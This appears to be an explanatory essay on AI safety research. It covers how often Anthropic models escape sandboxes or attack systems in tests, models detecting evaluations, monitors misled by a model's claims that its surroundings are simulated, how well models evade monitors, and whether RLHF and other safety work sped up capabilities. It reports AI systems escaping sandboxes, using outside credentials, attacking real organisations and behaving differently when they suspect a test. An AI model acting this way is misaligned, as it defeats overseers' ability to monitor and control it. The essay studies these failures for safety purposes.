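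To test the added tasks, the researchers took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of them. They compared it with the released model on 12 simulated scenarios. Another AI model scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, but people who reviewed individual transcripts thought its scores were reasonable. The half-trained copy averaged about 5.2 before this extra training. The released model averaged 4.1 and the copy trained on the broader set averaged 2.8, so the additional tasks more than doubled the improvement.

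There is also evidence that removing faulty tasks helps. The researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident and ran nine models through it. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. The ninth was a version of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and this training led it to attack the company in 38% of runs.

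Anthropic had early versions of the restraint tasks before it released Mythos 5, and it trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, partly because Anthropic had also trained it not to ask needless questions, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The research had produced a useful method, but the lab did not adopt it because its tests were too noisy to detect a difference that mattered, while the loss of usability was obvious.

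Later models had more of this training and fewer faulty tasks. Anthropic compared eight of them in two simulations. One recreated the hacking exercises. The other gave models ordinary software tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. Here are the results, roughly from the oldest model to the newest.

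| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox column shows real and fairly steady improvement. In the hacking column, Mythos 5.1 looks much safer than Mythos 5 but did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so most of the apparent progress there is a recovery from one unusually bad model. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too precisely, because an automated auditor kept changing each scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

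The same caution applies to Anthropic's best-known recent result. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, the news site Help Net Security reported that month. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that the new model is less likely to escape. The comparison again uses the worst model as its baseline. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, so the improvement seems to come from Anthropic's recent training in general rather than anything specific to Mythos 5.2.

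Because the sandbox was weak, the test measured whether a model would take an opportunity, not whether it could defeat good security. A rate of 3.1% is also less reassuring when many agents work at once. If each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had faced such an opportunity, about 37 would have taken it at a rate of 3.1%, compared with 468 at 39%. If agents can share what they find, one agent taking the opportunity may be enough to let others do the same.

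### Models that suspect a test

All these results come from simulations, and the models increasingly detect this. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), citing AISI's December findings, reported that Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs when the institute tested it before release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI warns that a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

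A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to look for cases where an internal sign of test awareness was linked to a specific choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

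A model might behave well during a test because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks that nothing it does is real. The second effect was visible in Anthropic's hacking simulation, where the model considered the situation fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful act. The true rate for Mythos 5.2 could therefore be lower or higher than 3.1%.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 was as suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox test as in AISI's, and so suspected nothing in only 4% of scenarios. If all of its bad behaviour came from those scenarios, it misbehaved in more than three-quarters of them. It is also possible that none of it did, and that the model always behaves well when it believes the stakes are real. Neither extreme is likely, but the 3.1% figure alone cannot rule out either.

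XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic's experiment with the half-trained copy supports the training explanation, because the two versions came from the same starting point and faced the same scenarios. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also shown that the additional training didn't make the model more likely to suspect it was being tested.

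Bad behaviour in a test gives stronger grounds for distrusting a model than a clean result gives for trusting it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The summer's incidents support this recommendation, because Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

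### Watching models at work

Tests before release can miss a lot, so labs also monitor their models, usually with a second AI system. After the incidents, Anthropic ran three of its monitoring systems on the records of Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model to see what the monitors would have caught.

The classifiers that Anthropic puts on its public models to block hacking would have stopped all three incidents. They were off, as is standard in tests of hacking skill, because they would also have blocked the exercises. A second system, which checks each proposed action in Anthropic's coding product, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by the research model, whose activity looked like a normal exercise. A third system, which reads records afterwards, would probably have missed the worst incident, which involved Mythos 5, but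 would have flagged the other two.

The monitor failed because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and gave it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. This is troubling because biased reasoning that misleads a model can also mislead the system that watches it. Anthropic has since built monitors that block escape attempts as they happen. These reliably caught the behaviour in all three records, although Anthropic designed them with such incidents in mind.

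AISI's results on monitoring are less favourable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. As models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out, monitors could miss more of it.

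In another experiment, AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without raising an alarm 45% of the time. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. Including the runs where it refused, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in about 16% of all runs.

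AISI's result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1% because Anthropic measured how often the model would take an opportunity that nobody had told it to take, while AISI measured how well it could evade a monitor when it tried. Models have become less willing to take such opportunities but better at evading monitors. If training ever fails to keep that willingness low, monitoring will be a weaker second defence than it was for earlier models.

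UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core part of safety. A monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and models have trouble keeping a forbidden subject out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words. But the institute sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Will the gains carry over to stronger models?

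Some of the people who run this research at Anthropic are dissatisfied with it. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both statements appear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

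Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and nobody knows how to measure such a number. The two men's description of the methods deserves more weight because they work with those methods every day and their description fits the results. Training made bad behaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it, and nobody can predict which situations will trigger it.

Stronger models could undo the gains. The restraint tasks work because the researchers know that a task is impossible, having made it so. If a model does research that no human can check, nobody may know when it should have stopped, and the training might reward a plausible excuse. Testing would become harder too. Anthropic expects that models may learn to recognise evaluations and behave better in them, learn to get round the monitors, and eventually act in ways too sophisticated for anyone to simulate realistically. Anthropic's *Risk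 Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

AISI warned in May that today's oversight might not last. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. The measurements AISI published in December support the warning.

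There is also reason to think part of the progress will last. Anthropic did not track biased reasoning before the incidents, so nobody was training against it directly. Yet when the researchers tested older models, they found that it had mostly declined from one generation to the next. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 averaged more than 5 on the ten-point scale, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Work on other faults had apparently reduced this one too. If good behavior carries over to situations nobody planned for, researchers do not need to foresee every danger a stronger model will encounter.

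The experiment with the cheating version of Opus 4.8 also suggests that the labs have found one real cause of dangerous behaviour. A lab can keep removing faulty tasks however capable its models become, provided it can still recognise those tasks. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably deal with the failures seen in the summer, but it calls robustly aligning extremely powerful models an unsolved problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the newest model's risk from misalignment is low, but disputes its decision that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for speeding up AI research.

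Mythos 5 is the best reason not to extrapolate the trend too far. It averaged about 4 for biased reasoning, up from about 2.4 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic learned how serious the problem was only after the model had attacked real systems. Leaving out the restraint tasks probably contributed to the rise, but Anthropic has not found a definitive cause, so it can't be sure that a later model won't regress in the same way.

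Nolan reports that company executives see no conflict between safety and capability, because stronger models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. The executives accept that the consequences can be worse when such a model does go wrong. If both are true, the total danger depends on whether failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is roughly thirteenfold, so if the average failure of a future model did more than 13 times as much damage, the expected harm would be higher than before.

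## Does safety research also speed up AI capabilities?

Safety research can make AI models more capable, easier to sell, or both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers developed and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Estimates of the preparation time lost in this case range from a few days to about four months.

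### How a safety result spills over

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment makes a model more useful. Customers therefore pay more for it, and the company can spend the money on training a stronger one. A dependable model also helps the lab's engineers with capability research. This matters more than it did in 2023, because models now do a growing share of that research. If an alignment team stops Claude from hiding faulty code, the people and models building the next Claude work faster.

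Capability work can also use ideas and resources from safety research. An interpretability researcher who works out how a network copies patterns from earlier in a text may give an engineer an idea for a network that copies them better. A lab can deliberately move the staff, software and data it assembled for an alignment project to capability work.

Safety tests can speed up capabilities work by giving other researchers a target. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions. Its creators hoped it would support experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, according to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later used it as a measure of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities carry the same risk. A developer can train a model on a hacking exercise that is scored automatically, and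 competitors can learn from published results that the ability is within reach.

### From alignment research to chatbots

RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer even when they can't write one or define what makes it good. It usually has four stages:

1. Engineers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on answers written by people.
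2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. A second network, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
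4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model makes it harder to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The result depends on what the people giving feedback reward. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to be less harmful. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical used the version from before the second round, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The same method produced both the helpfulness that sells a chatbot and the refusals that make it safer.

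Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, describes its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. He expected this to run into problems eventually, because people can't judge what they don't understand, and a deceptive system might do its damage before anyone could correct it. But most researchers he spoke to considered human judgements too expensive to train on at all, so they took little interest in these deeper problems. He wanted a working version that would get people to start solving them.

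When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating human feedback rather than collecting it from people. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. A first attempt with language models that year looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018 and finished its first language-model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined training from human feedback until it seemed ready for products, and some members began applying it there. Christiano left in early 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

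The safety research that was supposed to follow came more slowly. Christiano had hoped to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, but these needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considers this the best argument that the early work on RLHF achieved little, since researchers could have studied something that worked on small models and left RLHF to somebody else.

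### How much time did RLHF cost?

Christiano still thinks his work on RLHF did more good than harm. In early 2023 he judged that RLHF made little difference to companies' income, because a developer could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He argued that as the method became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it, and that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not among the top ten. He thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

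Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon anyway, because the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

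OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its convenient chat format and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. The comparison between the models is rough because OpenAI may have changed other things as well. It also provides little evidence about rare but embarrassing answers, which matter a great deal to a company with a reputation to protect.

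Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed this. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for its hostile replies in February 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft used the next best method instead of RLHF to train it, and Habryka argued that the result was unfit to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney is only one example, and outsiders had to guess how it was trained, so it can't settle how good the alternative to RLHF would have been.

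Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, or 2–5% of the yearly total of $200–500 billion. Christiano accepted that an increase of this size was plausible. He thought that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka put the difference at 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI and worried about the AI race.

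These figures cover the whole release of ChatGPT, and Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its effect. If RLHF's share was half, Christiano's range becomes half a week to two weeks and Habryka's becomes four to eight weeks, though Christiano would give RLHF a smaller share. Christiano also thought there was a better case for blaming safety-minded researchers for helping to train large language models in the first place.

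*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London-based AI company Conjecture, objects that small gains compound. Because progress looks exponential for long periods, Conjecture argues, a small early push can bring catastrophe much closer. How much closer depends on the kind of push. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days. But if the push permanently raises the growth rate by 1%, a milestone ten years away arrives about 36 days sooner. RLHF as a technique looks more like a one-off gain. The investors and competitors that ChatGPT attracted could have raised the growth rate, so Habryka's concern about the race is the more serious one.

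Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have left people underestimating AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised what it could do. Slower spending at first would also leave more room for a sudden increase later. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Conjecture replies that nobody can draw a clear line between revealing an ability that a model already has and discovering a new one. For a few years, only a small circle around the text game *AI Dungeon* knew that models did better when asked to reason step by step. Once the trick became public, labs trained models to do it, and the models' abilities improved significantly. This example suggests that keeping a technique quiet can delay progress, even though some of the delay may be lost later.

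### The "Safetywashing" study

The RLHF dispute raises the more general question of how to tell whether a supposed safety advance is really a capability advance. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to answer it with data in a study that appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a "truthfulness" test as a safety improvement.

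The researchers examined 26 chat models, which had been trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. All were publicly downloadable, from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers built a capability score from 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. That combination captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

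Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. They then calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. The researchers treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Here are some of the results for chat models.

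| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
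| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

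About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF because it measures the kind of alignment that human feedback produces. Its scores correlated with training compute as strongly as with capability, at 79.8%, so a lab could raise its score just by training a bigger model. Other tests had strongly negative correlations with capability, which shows that capability doesn't make a model safer in general. Models that knew more science also knew more about weapons, and more capable models flattered users more.

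The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should check each test against capability rather than trust an argument about what it ought to measure.

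The study can't show that capability causes the safety scores, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the researchers' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), and added that labs could reverse the weapons result by removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models. adamk, who co-wrote the study, agreed that the correlations were not causal and might not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. The sample was also less varied than it looks, since eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5.

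If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, that improvement is valuable even if it correlates highly with capabilities. But a high correlation suggests the problem may shrink without extra safety work, so researchers could do more good elsewhere. The study compared finished models, so it did not measure spillovers. That would require training the same model with and without a safety method and seeing which version was more capable, or tracing how the method affected investment.

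### Later evidence

More recent studies used different tests, so none is a strict replication. Wang and colleagues ran tests of AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and found that how closely safety scores tracked capability depended on what they measured. In one test, R-Judge, a model has to judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were better at R-Judge overall (a correlation of 71%) but hardly any better at recognising harmless records as harmless (16%). The correlation for harmless records had been 85% among the first nine models tested. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models on R-Judge's main score.

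Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional situations where blackmail or leaking secrets would be useful. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. The correlation was weaker in a larger group of 40, at −16%, but the uncertainty was too wide to establish a real change. This instability is a reason to be careful about the exact numbers in the 2024 study too. Models from different developers also differed in safety when their capability scores were similar. We would expect this if developers' choices affect safety, but Wang and colleagues warn that their data can't establish the cause.

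*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured models' willingness to use harmful tools separately from their ability to use them. Each model had a safe tool and a harmful tool that could both complete the same task, but the safe one returned errors while the pressure to finish increased. In these tests, a model's general capability was only weakly related to its willingness to choose the harmful tool. The tool's name strongly affected some models' choices. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases, but in 59.3% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though its description still warned of the consequences.

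In contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models that followed instructions better were generally safer, especially the commercial ones. The safety score excludes runs in which the model failed to carry out the task, and better safety training may explain part of the result.

These studies support the 2024 warning about misleading scores, but they don't show that safety and capability generally rise together. Scores on tests of knowledge and judgement tend to rise with capability, while results are mixed on tests of what a model does when it has a choice. Safety researchers can therefore find important problems that capability research won't solve, and work on those problems is less likely to be capability research presented as safety research.

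### When does the cost cancel the gain?

Suppose a safety result cuts the risk of existential catastrophe by two percentage points but also speeds up AI development. If each week of lost preparation adds half a point of risk, a four-week speed-up cancels the benefit. A one-week speed-up still lowers the risk by 1.5 points overall, while a six-week speed-up raises it by one point.

Nobody knows the real values for RLHF, but these invented ones show that Christiano and Habryka could agree completely about the safety benefit and still disagree about whether the work was worth doing. If half of ChatGPT's effect is assigned to RLHF, Christiano's estimate of the delay would leave a gain of 1 to 1.75 points, while Habryka's would leave somewhere between no gain and a loss of two points.

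Estimates of a method's benefit and harm must also rest on the same assumption about what would have happened otherwise. If another team would have found the method a year later, the first team deserves credit only for what the world gained from having it a year sooner, and blame only for speeding up capabilities in that year. Habryka complained that people defending RLHF had told him both that somebody else would have done the work anyway, so it did little harm, and that it might well not have happened without them, so it did a lot of good.

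Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so a week lost in 2018 matters less than a week lost just before such systems arrive. If losing an early week raises risk by only 0.1 points, the break-even speed-up rises from four weeks to 20. This higher threshold applies only if the research result brought the later stages forward without shortening them. If it permanently raised the rate of progress, it also shortened the period when safety work is most valuable.

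A set of projects can increase risk even if each one would reduce it alone. Conjecture warns that small accelerations would soon accumulate if every alignment researcher excused their own. Suppose ten projects each cut risk by two points but also speed up capabilities by three weeks, which adds back 1.5 points. Each project alone would reduce risk by half a point. If several fix the same faults, the ten together might cut risk by only ten points instead of 20. If their speed-ups add up in full, they would add 15 points, for a net increase of five. The speed-ups may also overlap, which would make the total less bad. A lab that approves projects one at a time could miss these combined effects.

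### Avoiding spillovers without giving up the research

Refusing all work that helps capabilities would be simple, but it would rule out a lot of useful research. Making models honest about their mistakes, reliable in unfamiliar situations and responsive to correction also makes them better products. Christiano compares keeping AI frustrating to use with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He also thinks fields advance by solving the problems in front of them, and that researchers who avoid anything useful would have little chance to test their theories.

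Companies can also adopt a safety method because it is useful. Anthropic might not have left its restraint tasks out of Mythos 5 if those tasks had improved the product. adamk and colleagues go further and say the ideal is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. Safety would then improve even at companies that didn't care about it. But such techniques would give every company a commercial reason to use them, so they may also speed up capabilities at more companies.

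Guest and colleagues propose comparing how much a project reduces risk with how much it adds to usefulness or capability. With the numbers above, a project that cuts risk by one point and loses no time is better than one that cuts it by two points and loses three weeks. They think governments and charities should favour the first kind, because companies already have good reasons to pay for the second. They also suggest asking outside experts, before a project begins, to look for ways it could backfire. This won't remove the uncertainty, since few people in 2017 could have predicted ChatGPT, but it would make researchers state how much acceleration they expect.

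For findings that help both safety and capability, they suggest sharing some only with groups that are working to reduce risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. An institute could tell several labs' safety teams about a new way to detect deception without publishing details that would help others build a better model. This is harder when the research is done inside a lab, where capability researchers may work nearby. Unless the lab keeps the finding from them too, secrecy slows its competitors but not its own capability work. Secrecy also makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and conflicts with Amodei's hope that other companies will copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

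Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to share selectively, because people can benefit from a test without seeing its contents. An institute could keep the tasks private, run them on a developer's model and return only the result. The developer would learn how capable its model was, but competitors would not get the tasks to train on.

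## Can safety work lead to riskier systems being built or released?

Safety work can raise the total risk from AI if it makes a lab willing to release or rely on a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. It might do so by fixing the minor faults that kept a system off the market while leaving the serious ones, or by making executives, investors and regulators more confident than the evidence justifies. It might also prevent the smaller accidents that would have persuaded governments to act. How much these effects matter depends on whether labs would hold back without safety research, and on whether anyone would act in response to smaller accidents.

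### The release arithmetic

Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of releasing a new system, and a release carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 40% of 20%, or 8%. Safety researchers then halve the chance that a release causes catastrophe, to 10%. If this makes the lab 70% likely to release the system, the total risk falls to 7%, but if it makes the lab 90% likely to do so, the total rises to 9%. The work reduces total risk only if the chance of release stays below 80%, double what it was before.

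If the lab was already more than 50% likely to release the system, that chance can't double, so halving the risk from a release lowers the overall risk. Smaller safety gains are easier to cancel. If the researchers had only cut the risk from a release from 20% to 18%, a rise in the chance of release from 40% to 45% would have increased the overall risk from 8% to 8.1%.

These sums assume that nothing bad happens if the lab holds its system back, but a rival might release a similar one. The table adds a rival whose system would carry a separate 10% risk.

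| What the rival does | Total risk before the safety work | After, if release is 70% likely | After, if release is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Releases only if the lab holds back | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Releases whatever the lab does | 17.2% | 16.3% | 18.1% |

Safety work that makes the lab's release very likely still helps if that release would keep the rival's system off the market. But if the rival goes ahead regardless, the work can again add risk by making the lab's own release more likely. A lab that cites competition to defend a release therefore has to show that it would stop or delay its rivals' releases. Habryka thought ChatGPT did the opposite by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

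### Fixing the faults that delay a release

Executives can only delay a release over problems they know about. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and "illegible" if it is too obscure or hard for them to grasp.

A company might have a coding agent that deletes a customer's files about once a week and would also, in rare circumstances, sabotage the training of its successor. The managers know about the deletions and won't sell the agent until the deletions are fixed, but their tests don't reveal the sabotage. Once the safety team fixes the deletions, the agent goes on sale, and researchers have less time to discover the worse problem. Dai concludes that work on legible problems, such as the deletions, may do little to reduce existential risk and may even increase it, while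 making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

Dai acknowledged a possible reply from Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, which is that researchers may have to solve the visible problems of current models before they can tackle the hidden problems of stronger ones. A commenter distrusted arguments that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could use the same defence, since their systems also do harm only if somebody deploys them too early. The commenter thought capability research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly.

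The clearest case of safety work enabling a release is Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to only a few organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Less than three months later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with filters that pass some questions to a weaker model, and wrote that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak.

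All that work concerned misuse. In its alignment tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the same model with looser filters, behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and that it sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. Mythos 5 was also one of the models that attacked real organisations during tests. The company had fixed the problem that was keeping the model off the market but had underestimated another that it had partly seen, as Dai's argument would lead us to expect. But the attacks happened in tests with the filters switched off, not because of the public release, and the filters do make misuse harder. Safety work made this release possible, but nobody has shown that the release increased the total risk.

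### False reassurance

A developer that trusts a model more will give it more to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far, yet rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was much more capable than its predecessors, and staff let it work with more autonomy. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, quotes the company's explanation that the model's unprecedented reliability and alignment had led staff to use it more broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* relays Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because clients will follow an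 expert onto routes they would never attempt with a novice.

As a hypothetical example, a model that misbehaves a quarter as often per task as its predecessor, but does five times as many unsupervised tasks, will misbehave 25% more in total. Bengio and colleagues add that the damage depends heavily on what a system is permitted to do, such as run code or move money. A lab can grant those permissions internally without releasing the system, so outsiders may never learn of the extra risk.

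This trust would be reasonable if the lab could measure safety accurately. But while developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors made the model significantly dangerous, though it wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

It is easier to falsely reassure investors and officials, because they can't inspect a model themselves and rely largely on what the lab and its assessors report. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a lab that adopts safety measures to satisfy employees, regulators or the public will choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them, which may be very different from those that reduce risk the most. Some of the effort may end up as "safety theater".

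The essay's author expects labs to impose roughly a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. Governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than debate which of the two figures to allow. So if a law requires labs to show that their risk is below some limit, the author expects the limit to look strict and the risk assessments to be wrong. The forecast is one person's judgement, but whatever the exact figure, a low limit offers little protection if nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell when a lab has exceeded it.

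Good test results don't always reassure a government. Despite thousands of hours of testing, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control rules days after their launch, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*.

### How much safety does a lab give back?

Economists call it risk compensation when people use something more dangerously once it becomes safer. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no such effect, but the evidence is stronger for NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race.

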